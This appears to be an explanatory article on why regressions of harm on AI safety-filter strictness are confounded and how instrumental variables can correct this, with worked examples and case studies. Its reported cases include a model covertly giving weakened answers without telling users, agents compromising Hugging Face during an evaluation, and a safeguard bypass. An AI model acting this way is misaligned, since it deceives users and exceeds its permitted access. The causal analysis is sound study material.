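# Estimating how AI safety settings change harm: bias in regressions on deployment data and correction with instrumental variables

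## What does it mean for a safety setting to change the harm rate?

A safety setting is an adjustable safeguard on a deployed AI system, such as the threshold at which a filter blocks a request before it reaches a chatbot. Developers and auditors want to know how much harm a given setting prevents. A developer that logs its settings alongside harmful incidents can run a regression, which fits a curve of average harm against strictness, to see whether harm falls as strictness rises. The curve can be misleading because people tend to tighten safeguards where they expect trouble. Strict settings are then more common where the risk is higher, so a filter that works can look useless or even harmful.

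Economists have dealt with the same difficulty for about a century, in data on subjects such as prices and schooling. One remedy uses an instrument, an outside influence that changes the setting for reasons unrelated to danger. *Instrumental Variable Estimation of Nonparametric Models* (Newey and Powell, 2003) shows how to use an instrument to estimate a whole cause-and-effect curve without assuming its shape. Applying this method to AI safeguards remains a proposal, since nobody seems to have published an application to a refusal threshold.

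### A filter with a dial

Suppose a developer serves one assistant to several thousand business customers, including an insurer, a games studio and a forum for amateur chemists. All their traffic passes through the same kind of filter, but its strictness varies by customer. Every week the developer logs each customer's strictness and the harm discovered.

The filter uses a trained classifier to score each piece of text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be harmful. Ordinary software then blocks any text that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter. At 0.9, it blocks only text the classifier scores as very likely to be harmful, while at 0.3 it also blocks a good deal of borderline text.

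Commercial products work much like this. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes how the filters for its Gemini models sort the classifier's score into four levels (negligible, low, medium, high). The customer picks the level at which blocking starts, from "low", which blocks the most content, to "high", which blocks the least. The choice depends on the business. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example of a developer writing video-game dialogue, who may accept more content that the filter rates as dangerous.

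Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured the effect of changing a safety setting. They put a scoring model called Jev in front of a small open language model and used 970 test prompts. Of these, 720 were labeled "harmful" and 250 were harmless questions, many worded to sound alarming.

| Blocking threshold | Harmful-labelled prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
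|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% |

The right-hand column shows why developers do not set every filter to its strictest level. In the middle column, "answered" means only that a reply got through, and that reply may be safe. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's replies to harmful-labelled prompts and found that six were safe.

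The table is easy to interpret because every row uses the same 970 prompts. Cognetti and Krishnamachari stored the model's replies and Jev's scores once, then applied each threshold to the stored material, so a difference between rows can only come from the threshold. In the weekly log of a live service, the insurer's staff and the amateur chemists have different settings and also send different requests, so a difference in their harm rates can also come from the requests.

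### Setting, harm, risk and response

In the log, one unit is one customer in one week. Four symbols describe it.

- **x** is the strictness of the setting, scaled so that a higher x blocks more. For a threshold filter, one minus the threshold will do: a threshold of 0.765 gives x = 0.235, and a threshold of 0.50 gives x = 0.50.
- **y** is the harm rate, the number of harmful outcomes per 100,000 conversations in that unit. The log contains only recorded harm, the part that reports, classifiers or reviewers detect. For the moment, take the two as equal, though imperfect detection brings errors of its own. A plain count also gives an insult the same weight as a usable recipe for poison, so an analyst may want a separate y for each type of harm.
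- **u** is unobserved risk: danger that influenced the choice of setting and also affects harm, but is missing from the analyst's data. An account manager's bad feeling after a call with the chemistry forum is a good example. Had the manager typed it into a field that the analyst can read, it would no longer belong to u.
- **g** is the structural response function. Its value g(x) is the average harm rate that would follow if the developer fixed the setting at x for every unit, insurer and chemists alike, and left everything else about them as it was.

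Other papers use different notation for g. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses E[Y(a)], the average outcome if the system always took decision a, where Y can be a safety metric. *Instrumental and Proximal Causal Inference with Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses E[Y|do(X=x)], where "do" means that X is set to x rather than observed to equal x.

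### Two averages that are easy to confuse

The usual model, which Newey (2013) sets out in *Nonparametric Instrumental Variables Estimation*, splits each unit's harm into a part due to the setting and a remainder:

y = g(x) + e

The remainder e holds everything else that pushes a unit's harm above or below the average response. Unobserved risk is in there, along with luck and whatever was in the news that week. By convention e averages zero over all units together. It need not average zero among the units that share a particular setting, and the whole problem comes from this. Averaging both sides over the units at setting x gives

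E[y|x] = g(x) + E[e|x]

The left-hand side is the conditional expectation, the average harm among units that happened to have setting x. A flexible regression with plenty of data will estimate it well, but g(x) is the harm that would occur if we set x ourselves. The difference between the two, E[e|x], is how much more dangerous than average the customers at x are for reasons other than the filter.

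Decisions usually turn on a comparison of two settings, say a lenient x₀ and a strict x₁. Hartford, Lewis and colleagues (2016), in *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks*, write out what a regression delivers in that case. Without their extra variables for observed customer traits, it is

E[y|x₁] − E[y|x₀] = (g(x₁) − g(x₀)) + (E[e|x₁] − E[e|x₀])

The difference in g is the effect of tightening the filter. The difference in e is the gap in underlying danger between customers with the strict setting and those with the lenient one. This gap would appear in the log even if the filter did nothing.

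The two averages are equal when E[e|x] = 0 at every x, which random assignment ensures. If the developer chose each customer's strictness by lottery, the chemistry forum would be as likely as the insurer to get a lenient setting. The forum would still have a large e, but dangerous customers would be spread evenly across the settings, apart from chance, so the plain regression would estimate g. Newey treats ordinary regression as the special case of the model in which E[e|x] = 0.

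### High-risk and low-risk customers

Suppose instead that there is no lottery and customers fall into two groups. High-risk customers let anonymous members of the public use the assistant on subjects where a bad answer can injure someone. Low-risk customers have office staff who ask it about expense forms. The developer knows roughly which customers are in which group, and puts the high-risk group on a strict setting and the low-risk group on a lenient one.

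Assume that the filter works, so that in either group a strict setting produces less harm than a lenient one. Assume too that it does not work miracles: high-risk customers on the strict setting still see more harm than low-risk customers on the lenient setting. From most harm to least, the possible combinations then run as follows:

1. high-risk customers, lenient setting
2. high-risk customers, strict setting
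3. low-risk customers, lenient setting
4. low-risk customers, strict setting

The log contains only the middle two figures. Both are accurate, and the one for the strict setting shows more harm, so the regression slopes up. But the response function g averages over both groups at each setting. Each group has less harm under the strict setting, so g(strict) is lower than g(lenient) and the response function slopes down.

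Collecting the log for another year would not help, because every new customer would fall into one of the same two combinations. More generally, the economist Susan Athey said in an article from Stanford's business school that some problems can't be solved with more data or cleverer algorithms.

This is confounding. The customer's underlying danger affects both the setting and the harm, so the conditional expectation differs from the response function. Economists call such a setting endogenous. Frauen and colleagues consider another case in AI operations, a router that decides which language model handles each query. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model can look worse in the logs than it is. Hartford and colleagues use the example of air fares, which are high around holidays because demand is high. A naive regression therefore implies that raising prices sells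 more tickets.

Confounding can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. A customer that is very concerned about safety may choose a strict filter and also vet its users, and a regression's estimate of the filter's effect would then include the effect of the vetting.

An obvious fix is to compare only customers who look alike in the log, with the same industry, country and share of anonymous users. This works if the log records everything that affects both the choice of setting and harm, and if customers who look alike still differ in how strict their settings are. For query routing, Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the logged information is enough. For filters, there is some reason to doubt that it is, because u is defined as what the log leaves out.

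An instrument z is a variable that shifts the setting, is unrelated to unobserved risk, and affects harm only through the setting. For air fares, Hartford and colleagues suggest the cost of fuel, which changes ticket prices for reasons unrelated to demand. An integral equation relates these price changes to g.

### When customers respond differently

In the equation y = g(x) + e, e does not change with x, so tightening the filter by a given amount removes the same number of harms per 100,000 conversations in every deployment. This simplification is implausible, because a filter that stops half of all harmful replies will prevent many on the chemistry forum and almost none at the insurer.

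Imbens and Newey (2002), in *Identification and Estimation of Triangular Simultaneous Equations Models Without Additivity*, object to additive models because an additive error can't represent hidden differences in how much people gain from a choice. Those differences are often the reason analysts worry about endogenous choices. One of the quantities Imbens and Newey study instead is the average structural function, which is the average outcome over the whole population with x held fixed. That is how g was defined above, so the definition is still valid where the additive equation fails, but the objection applies more to methods that rely on the equation.

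Because g averages over all customers, it is useful for choosing a default for everyone, but it may poorly predict what a stricter filter would do for one particular forum.

### Forecasting and intervening

None of this makes E[y|x] the wrong quantity for every purpose. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two people who both want to know about rain. One is deciding whether to carry an umbrella and needs only the chance of rain. The other is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought, and has to know whether dancing causes rain. If π is the payoff, a the action and y the outcome, the value of doing slightly more of a is

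dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂y) × (∂y/∂a)

The term ∂π/∂a is the direct payoff of the action. For an umbrella, this payoff depends on the weather, so estimating it requires a prediction of y. The term ∂y/∂a is the effect of the action on the outcome, which takes causal knowledge to estimate. Umbrellas do not affect rain, so ∂y/∂a is zero and a good forecast is enough to decide whether to carry one.

Deciding how many incident reviewers to hire for next month is an umbrella problem, at least if the number of reviewers has little influence on the number of incidents. The developer should use E[y|x] for it. g would do worse, because a strict setting is a sign that somebody thought the customer dangerous, and a forecast should use that information.

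Choosing a threshold is different because both terms matter. Stricter settings directly increase refusals of harmless requests, which rose from 4.0% to 10.8% in the Jev test when the threshold went from 0.765 to 0.50. They also change harm, at a rate given by the slope of g. A developer who changes the threshold in small steps still needs to know g. *Policy Improvement with Terrible but Valid Instruments* (Lin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies a decision-maker who makes only small changes to each unit's existing setting, where the original choice may have depended on unobserved risk. If the change at setting x is a small amount δ(x), average harm changes by about E[g′(x)δ(x)], where g′ is the slope of g. In the two-group example, the regression slope has the opposite sign, so a developer who followed it would loosen filters in small steps, each of which would slightly increase harm.

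Forecasts also become inaccurate once somebody acts on them. The curve E[y|x] assumes that people keep choosing settings as they did before, and Hartford and colleagues point out that a change of policy breaks the old relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose the developer reads the upward-sloping regression, decides that strict filters do no good and moves the chemistry forum to a lenient setting. The lenient group's average harm then rises above what the curve predicted, because the group now includes a dangerous customer. A related problem occurs in medicine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* warns that models which predict patients' outcomes can do harm when doctors use them to choose treatments, and recommends judging such models by how treatment and outcomes change.

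An auditor who has to say whether a safeguard works also needs to know its causal effect. The auditor should compare g at the present setting with g with the filter off, but no high-risk customer in the log may ever have had the filter off. An auditor who used the regression instead could fail an effective filter because dangerous customers rely on it, or pass a useless one because careful customers like it.

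## Do developers set safeguards in response to risk?

The example of high-risk and low-risk customers assumed that a developer puts riskier customers on stricter settings. OpenAI does this. It said in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1 ahead of the release of its Astra model, that the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts "assessed as higher risk".

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a similar rule that ties strictness for individual users to recorded harm. According to its *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may temporarily make its detection models more sensitive for people who repeatedly break its rules, and may lift the extra filtering after a period with few or no violations.

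Anthropic gives looser settings to customers it trusts. In June 2026 it released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, has extra filters on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, has some of those filters lifted. Comparing their harm rates would mean comparing the public under strict filters with selected professionals under looser ones, much as in the two-group example.

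Across customers, then, the premise is company policy. Settings also change over time, and there the reasons are more mixed.

### The filters on Claude Fable 5

In its June 9 launch announcement, Anthropic described new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

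Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. It said it went further because it was concerned about well-resourced attackers and because the models were getting better at real scientific work. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Anthropic also accepted overly broad filters so that it could release Fable 5 soon. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports trying the filters with the question "What is protein?" and concludes that they are almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

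A fourth filter covered frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the company added it for fear of speeding up rivals who might lack comparable safeguards. At first, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to such requests without telling users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that AI researchers reacted fiercely, although Anthropic expected the limits to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. By June 11, the company had replaced the hidden limits with a switch to an Opus model that was visible to users.

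On June 12 the US government placed export controls on both models, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

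Anthropic maintained that the bypass had exposed nothing unusual, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the company tightened the filter in response to the report and the government's reaction, even though its own estimate of the danger had hardly changed. However, Anthropic had an interest in playing the report down.

On August 7, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier, which switches flagged requests to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the reason as false positives, in which people asking about lab results or symptoms were repeatedly switched to the weaker model. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

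Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, the band of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks anyway, because the model had become more capable. But other updates brought false positives below their level at Fable 5's launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented the release partly as an answer to customers' concerns.

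Anthropic also charges for some refusals. Developers who use Claude through its API usually pay nothing when a classifier refuses a request before any output. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they do pay if the category is biology, frontier AI development or attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and it chose categories in which it measured few false positives as of September 2026. The charge doesn't change the filter's strictness, but if it leads attackers to send fewer requests, harm could fall while x stays the same.

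Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes filters on the current model that still send many flagged cybersecurity and biology requests to weaker models, and adjusted safeguards for teams that pass verification.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, and xAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while running a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, describes the response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, isolated risky workloads more strictly and expanded its monitoring. The expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the workloads it monitors.

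OpenAI was clearly reacting to danger here, but the changes protect its own training and testing. They do not change the refusal threshold that a customer faces, so an analyst would be wrong to enter August 18 as the date of a stricter x.

OpenAI concluded from its tests that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and it trained the model to refuse more firmly. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company expected the safeguards to interfere with some legitimate work at launch.

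xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, restricted its image tools after the harm had become public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* on January 9 that xAI had limited image generation to paying subscribers. Researchers had found Grok producing thousands of non-consensual sexualized images an hour. On January 14, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), the company stopped all users, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The broadcaster DW reported that xAI also blocked the generation of such images in places where they are illegal.

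### Which reasons cause confounding

The reasons in these cases sort roughly as follows.

| Reason for the change | Examples | Does it confound? |
|---|---|---|
| Measured risk | Capability tests before Fable 5 and Astra; the Amazon bypass; counts of Grok images; a user's recorded violations | Not if the analyst has the measurement and settings still vary after adjusting for it |
| Risk known only to internal teams | OpenAI's assessments of accounts; Anthropic's evidence of large-scale attempts to get around its filters | Yes, for anyone without that information |
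| Reasons unrelated to risk | Complaints about hidden limits; false positives in biology; the wish to release Fable 5 early | No, unless risk decides where the developer acts |

Analysts can easily overlook the first row's condition that settings still vary. Everyone who moved to Fable 5.1 got a more capable model and a wider safety margin together. An analyst can adjust for capability by comparing only users of the same model, but those users all have the same margin, so the comparison can't show the margin's effect.

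Whether a risk belongs in the first row or the second depends on who does the analysis. An OpenAI employee who can read the account assessments can include them in the regression, but for an outside auditor who cannot read them, they are part of u. The sign and size of the resulting error depend on how this hidden risk correlates with the settings.

Complaints about false positives look like the most useful reason for changing a safeguard, from an analyst's perspective, because they come from people whose requests were harmless. Some caution is still needed. In August, Anthropic responded to false positives by loosening its filter on everyday health questions, but it kept the filter on virology. Anyone comparing biology topics after that change would find stricter filtering on dangerous topics than on safe ones.

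The same change also makes x itself hard to interpret. The retrained classifier blocks less, and Anthropic reports that it is better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. If harm stayed flat afterwards, a regression on the share of requests blocked would suggest that strictness had never mattered, even though the classifier's better accuracy could have offset its looser blocking.

### Comparing dates, customers and requests

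The simplest way to estimate a safeguard's effect is to compare harm before and after it changes. For Fable 5's stricter cybersecurity classifier, the "before" period is about three days, from the launch on June 9 to the suspension on June 12. The users may also have changed, because when Fable 5 came back, most subscription plans included it only until July 7, within limits, and after that subscribers had to use credits. The August change allows a better comparison because it applied to biology. An analyst could compare the change in biological harm with the change in cybersecurity harm over the same weeks, assuming the two would otherwise have moved together.

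Both the settings and the people using them vary more across customers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three levels of looser cybersecurity safeguards since October 6. A company can give different levels to different teams, so an analyst could remove differences between firms by comparing two teams at one firm, but the teams would still do different work. Staff with "Red Team Access", the middle level, test systems by attacking them. Their employer must attest to background checks and strong login security, which should make misuse rarer. But their ordinary work resembles an attack, and a classifier might record it as harm. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger. Anthropic can also withdraw access from customers whose activity violates its policies, which moves them back to a strict setting.

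An analyst could instead follow the same users before and after Anthropic applies its enhanced filters. This removes permanent differences between users, but Anthropic applies the filters after a period of unusually bad behavior, and some of these users would have improved anyway. The comparison would therefore overstate how much the filters reduce harm. Comparing users with and without enhanced filters in the same week would tend to understate it, because the filtered users are the repeat offenders.

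**Across requests.** Even with a single threshold, the classifier blocks some requests and allows others. Comparing all blocked requests with all allowed ones would not show the effect of blocking, because the classifier blocks the requests that look dangerous. Requests that score just above and just below the threshold are more alike, so comparing them could show the effect of blocking near that point, but it would reveal little about requests with much higher or lower scores.

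When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, a weaker model often answers it, and that answer could also do harm. The weaker model changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 between June and August. For customers who use Anthropic's automatic fallback, one flagged request can also send later requests in the same conversation to the weaker model for about an hour. An analyst who treated those later requests as independent would count harmless follow-up questions as separate blocks.

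### What data are public

None of these companies seems to publish what the regression needs most, harm rates by setting.

Developers mostly publish figures about blocking. The 5% of sessions, the 0.03% of traffic and the 85% reduction all measure how often a filter is triggered. The 99% and 91.5% figures come from tests of whether safeguards withstand known tricks. These figures help establish x but don't give a value for y.

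The available figures on misuse are not in a form that a regression can use. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. That total combines accounts regardless of their filter setting, and a ban is an enforcement decision that may come before any harm or long after it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies from seven areas of harm, covering December 2025 to August 2026. It includes only cases that Anthropic detected and chose to describe, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate. Anthropic also used what it learned from these cases to strengthen its safeguards, which is further evidence that past harm influences later settings.

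The API returns a category such as "cyber" or "bio" with many refusals, so a large business customer could work out refusal rates for its own traffic. It doesn't return the classifier's score or threshold, and the customer would have to measure any harm itself.

Anthropic's own analysts are much better placed, but they have to work quickly. The company requires traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability to be kept for 30 days, and deletes it after that in almost all cases. A researcher studying the June filters in December would depend on whatever labels and totals somebody had saved at the time.

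Grok comes closest to providing a public measure of harm, because outsiders could count the images it posted on X. But the count of "thousands an hour" doesn't include the total number of requests. Estimating the effect of the January restrictions would require that total and a second count, made the same way after xAI changed the settings.

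## How far can regression mislead, and when does it reverse the sign?

The bias in the regression E[y|x] = g(x) + E[e|x] comes from E[e|x], the extra danger of the customers at setting x. If this danger grows more slowly with strictness than g falls, the regression still slopes down but understates how much the filter reduces harm. If it grows faster, the regression slopes up. Both can happen in the same log if, for example, a developer reserves the strictest settings for a few alarming customers. Harm might then fall between lenient and medium settings and rise at the strictest ones.

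For a straight line, the error has a simple formula. Let g(x) = a + bx, so that b is the true slope. The slope of the fitted line is cov(x,y)/var(x), where the covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together and the variance measures how much one of them varies. Now put a + bx + e in place of y. The constant a drops out, cov(x,bx) equals b × var(x), and the result is

regression slope = b + cov(x,e)/var(x)

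The second term is the bias, which is positive when more dangerous customers tend to have stricter settings and negative when safer customers do.

### A worked example

Suppose that harm and strictness follow these two equations, with invented numbers:

y = 40 − 6x + 12u + noise

x = 0.5z + 0.6u + v

x is now measured in standard deviations from the average setting, so a customer at x = 1 has a fairly strict filter. Raising x by one unit removes 6 harms per 100,000 conversations, and raising hidden danger, u, by one unit adds 12. The term 0.6u is the developer's reaction to danger. The setting also depends on an instrument, z, and on v, which covers all other influences. u, z and v are independent of each other and of the noise. With variances of 1 for z and u and 0.39 for v, the variance of x is 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.39 = 1.

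Here e is 12u plus noise, and x and e have only u in common. Their covariance is 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, so the regression slope is −6 + 7.2 = +1.2. Regression on the log therefore gives an estimate that each filter step adds 1.2 harms, when it actually removes six.

To see where the number comes from, compare customers at x = 1 with customers at x = 0. If all the variables follow bell curves, hidden danger averages 0.6 among the stricter group, which adds 7.2 harms. The filter removes 6. The log therefore shows 41.2 harms for the stricter group and 40 for the other. If the developer moved every customer to x = 1, harm would average 34. (The variation in x that comes from z is enough to recover the −6.)

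The sign reverses only because the bias is larger than the effect. If the filter had removed 20 harms per step, the same confounding would have left a slope of −12.8, which understates the effect but has the right sign. More effective safeguards take more confounding to reverse. In the Jev test, adding a filter with a threshold of 0.765 cut the number of harmful-labeled prompts answered by a factor of about 16. If harm is proportional to that number, customers with the filter would have to send about 16 times as many such prompts as unfiltered customers before they looked worse in the log. Tightening the threshold to 0.50 only roughly halved the number again, so customers with the tighter filter would have to send only about twice as many as those at 0.765 to look worse. Sign reversal is therefore a greater risk when a developer studies small adjustments to a filter than when it studies whether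 to have one.

### Milton Friedman's thermostat

If each step of hidden danger adds 10 harms instead of 12, the bias is 6 and the regression slope is zero. The filter works as well as before, but there is no relation between strictness and harm in the log.

This is an example of the argument known as Milton Friedman's thermostat. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Friedman (2003) compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature in a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature in the same room with a reasonably good one. The Federal Reserve had learned to offset changes in velocity, the rate at which money changes hands. It held monetary growth to 3.2% a year while velocity rose between 1988 and 1997, then raised it to 7.5% while velocity fell. Inflation stayed low and fairly stable throughout. A plot of inflation against monetary growth for those years could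 have suggested that money has no effect on prices, although Friedman believed the opposite.

A post on the economics blog Worthwhile Canadian Initiative, which The American Prospect quotes at length, draws a lesson for regressions that Friedman's article on central banking did not. It uses the example of a car on a hilly road. A skilled driver presses the gas pedal on the way up and eases off on the way down, so the speed never changes. A passenger who knew nothing about cars would see the pedal moving while the speed stayed the same, and might conclude that the pedal does nothing and that the hills do nothing either.

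A less skilled driver presses the accelerator on hills, but not hard enough, so the car slows down whenever the pedal goes down. The same thing happens in the example with a slope of +1.2, where the developer tightens the filter for dangerous customers, but not enough to bring their harm down to the level of other customers.

The regression slope can be zero even if the developer controls harm imperfectly. Suppose a developer wants the same expected harm from every customer and uses whatever it knows to set each customer's filter. Some customers will cause more or less harm than it expects, but if its predictions are right on average at each setting, average harm won't vary with strictness. A flat regression can therefore result from a working filter and a sensible policy, but also from a useless filter with randomly chosen settings.

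The argument is older than Friedman's article, and economists first used it against Friedman. Peston (1972), in *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments*, credits Kareken and Solow with pointing out in 1963, in a criticism of Friedman, that a perfectly successful monetary policy would show no correlation with economic activity. (The "instruments" in Peston's title are policy levers, so they correspond to x here and not to z.)

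Peston then worked out a simple case in which the target, such as national output, depends on its own previous value, last period's policy and random shocks. The policy that minimizes swings in the target has zero correlation with the target one period later. An imperfect policy can have a positive or a negative correlation, whether it calms the economy or makes it swing more. Peston concludes that "signs are no help at all". Peston judges policies by the size of the swings, while a developer choosing filters mostly wants to lower the average. But the sign doesn't help with averages either, because in the filter example a true slope of −6 is compatible with a regression slope of either sign.

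### Bias that flatters the safeguard

Now suppose safer customers choose stricter settings, so that x = 0.5z − 0.6u + v. The coefficient on u in the harm equation is again 12. The covariance becomes −7.2 and the regression slope is −6 − 7.2 = −13.2, more than twice the true effect. If the filter had no effect, the regression would still give a slope of −7.2.

This error is harder to notice because the result is what people hoped for. A developer who believed the result would overestimate how much a stricter threshold reduces harm, and might accept refusing many harmless requests in return for reductions that don't happen.

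Users who pick their own language model self-select in a similar way. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model known for it and then rates its summaries favorably. Such ratings make the model look better than it would if everyone used it.

Both kinds of selection probably operate in a real deployment. The two biases then partly cancel, and the sign of cov(x,e) depends on which is stronger. An analyst who knows that sign can at least use the regression estimate as a bound on the true effect.

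### Why more data do not help

The number of customers doesn't appear in the bias formula, so a larger log reduces the uncertainty around the regression slope without reducing its bias.

If the noise in y has a standard deviation of 7.2 in the example with a slope of +1.2, harm rates scatter around the regression line with a standard deviation of 12. With 100 independent units, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −1.2 to 3.6, and a careful analyst would report no clear effect. With 10,000 units, it runs from 0.96 to 1.44, and the analyst would report with high statistical confidence that strict filters are associated with more harm. This correctly describes the log, but anyone who took it for the filter's effect would be more confident in a wrong conclusion than they would have been with 100 units.

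Frauen and colleagues describe a parallel problem in model evaluation. If a language model that favors long answers acts as the judge, and there are no unbiased human labels, judging more answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. In Jin and Syrgkanis's set-up, which combines a large log of self-selected usage with a small experiment, no log is big enough to identify the causal effect without the experiment's randomization. This limit applies to logs without another source of unconfounded variation, such as a valid instrument, which their set-up doesn't include.

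### Adjusting for logged risk scores

More columns can help where more rows cannot. Suppose the log contains a risk score for each customer, and the analyst adds it to the regression. In the example with a slope of +1.2, the result depends on what the score measures:

| Variable added to the regression | Slope on strictness |
|---|---|
| None | +1.2 |
| Hidden danger itself (u) | −6.0 |
| A score that is half u and half unrelated error | −1.6 |
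| A score that predicts harm but is unrelated to u and to the settings | +1.2 |
| The instrument (z) | +3.6 |

Controlling for u, as in the second row, removes the bias completely because the remaining variation in strictness comes only from z and v. Controlling for the noisy score in the third row removes a good part of the bias. The estimate now has the right sign but is only about a quarter of the true effect. Controlling for the score in the fourth row makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce its bias.

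Adjusting for a score can remove the bias even if the score measures danger inaccurately, as long as it contains what the person who chose the setting knew. Suppose that the developer set filters using a crude questionnaire and had no other information about danger. Adjusting for the questionnaire would then remove the bias even if it predicted harm badly, because its mistakes would have influenced the settings too. Developers should therefore log the information behind each setting when someone chooses it. A more accurate score calculated later is no substitute, and it may add bias if it draws on harm that the filter has already affected.

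The last row is the surprising one. The instrument has nothing to do with danger, yet adding it to the regression as a control triples the slope in the wrong direction. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, explain why. They write the size of the bias as a product:

size of bias = S × C_Y × C_D × |ρ|

S is the scatter in harm that the regression leaves unexplained, divided by the scatter in strictness that the logged variables leave unexplained. An analyst can calculate S, but the other factors depend on u and require judgment. C_Y and C_D reflect how much u explains of the leftover variation in harm and in strictness, respectively, and ρ measures how strongly the two resulting errors are correlated. In the example without controls, the product is 12 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 1 = 7.2, as before.

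Controlling for a logged variable that predicts harm reduces the numerator of S, which limits how large the bias can be, while controlling for one that predicts strictness reduces the denominator and allows a larger bias. Adding z to the regression removes some of the unconfounded variation in settings, so confounded variation makes up a larger share of what remains. Analysts who include every available column in a regression risk doing this by accident.

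Chernozhukov and colleagues also use the formula to bound a regression's bias. Suppose an analyst assumes only that hidden danger explains at most 36% of the variation in strictness. The bias is then at most 12 × 0.75 = 9, so the true slope lies between −7.8 and +10.2. This range contains the correct value, but it also contains values that would mean the filter does serious harm.

Sources disagree about whether adjustment works when the developer behaves like a thermostat. According to the post about the car, adding the hill to the regression doesn't help. With a perfect driver, the pedal and the hill always change together, so no regression can separate their effects. With an imperfect driver, the post claims, the regression picks up only the driver's errors. But *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, considers a house whose owner measures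 the outside temperature every morning and adjusts the heating. It concludes that if the owner is at all sloppy, a regression on both heating and outside temperature gets both effects right.

The source of the errors explains the difference. In the house, the errors are random and unrelated to anything else that warms the rooms, so they work like a small experiment. But a driver may press harder because of a headwind that the passenger can't feel, and then the leftover pedal movement is confounded. For a filter, adjusting for the risk score is enough if customers with equal scores have different settings for reasons like z and v, but not if the differences come from an account manager's private worries.

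Evidence from advertising suggests that even very detailed logs can leave out a lot. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tried to recover the known effects of advertising campaigns in 663 large randomized experiments on Facebook without using the randomization. Even with more than 5,000 features for each user and two modern adjustment methods, they could not do so reliably. The two methods also disagreed with each other. For one group of outcomes, one method estimated a median increase due to advertising of 83% and the other estimated 173%. Ad targeting differs from filter setting, but an AI developer with a few dozen columns on each customer has little reason to expect better results.

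### The problem in language-model systems

Besides the query router described earlier, Frauen and colleagues discuss systems that choose which text to send to a user. They list "safety heuristics" among the influences on that choice. By the same reasoning, a system that adds a safety instruction whenever a conversation looks risky will record more problems in conversations with the instruction than in those without it.

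Their paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't measure the bias. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025), which they cite, gives some idea of its size. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis used SPROUT, a benchmark in which 13 models had each answered about 44,000 prompts. To imitate a log, they kept only one model's answer per prompt and were more likely to keep answers from the more accurate models. They then trained routers on this log.

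When cost was not counted, a standard router that ignored the selection scored 66.9. A router that adjusted for the selection by fitting a separate outcome model for each language model scored 83.3, and one trained on all the answers scored 86.0. The first two routers also differ in other ways, so selection may not explain the whole gap between them. The prompt alone determined the selection in this simulation, so an analyst with the prompts had everything needed to adjust for it. The simulation therefore did not test how well adjustment works when the log lacks something that influenced the choice.

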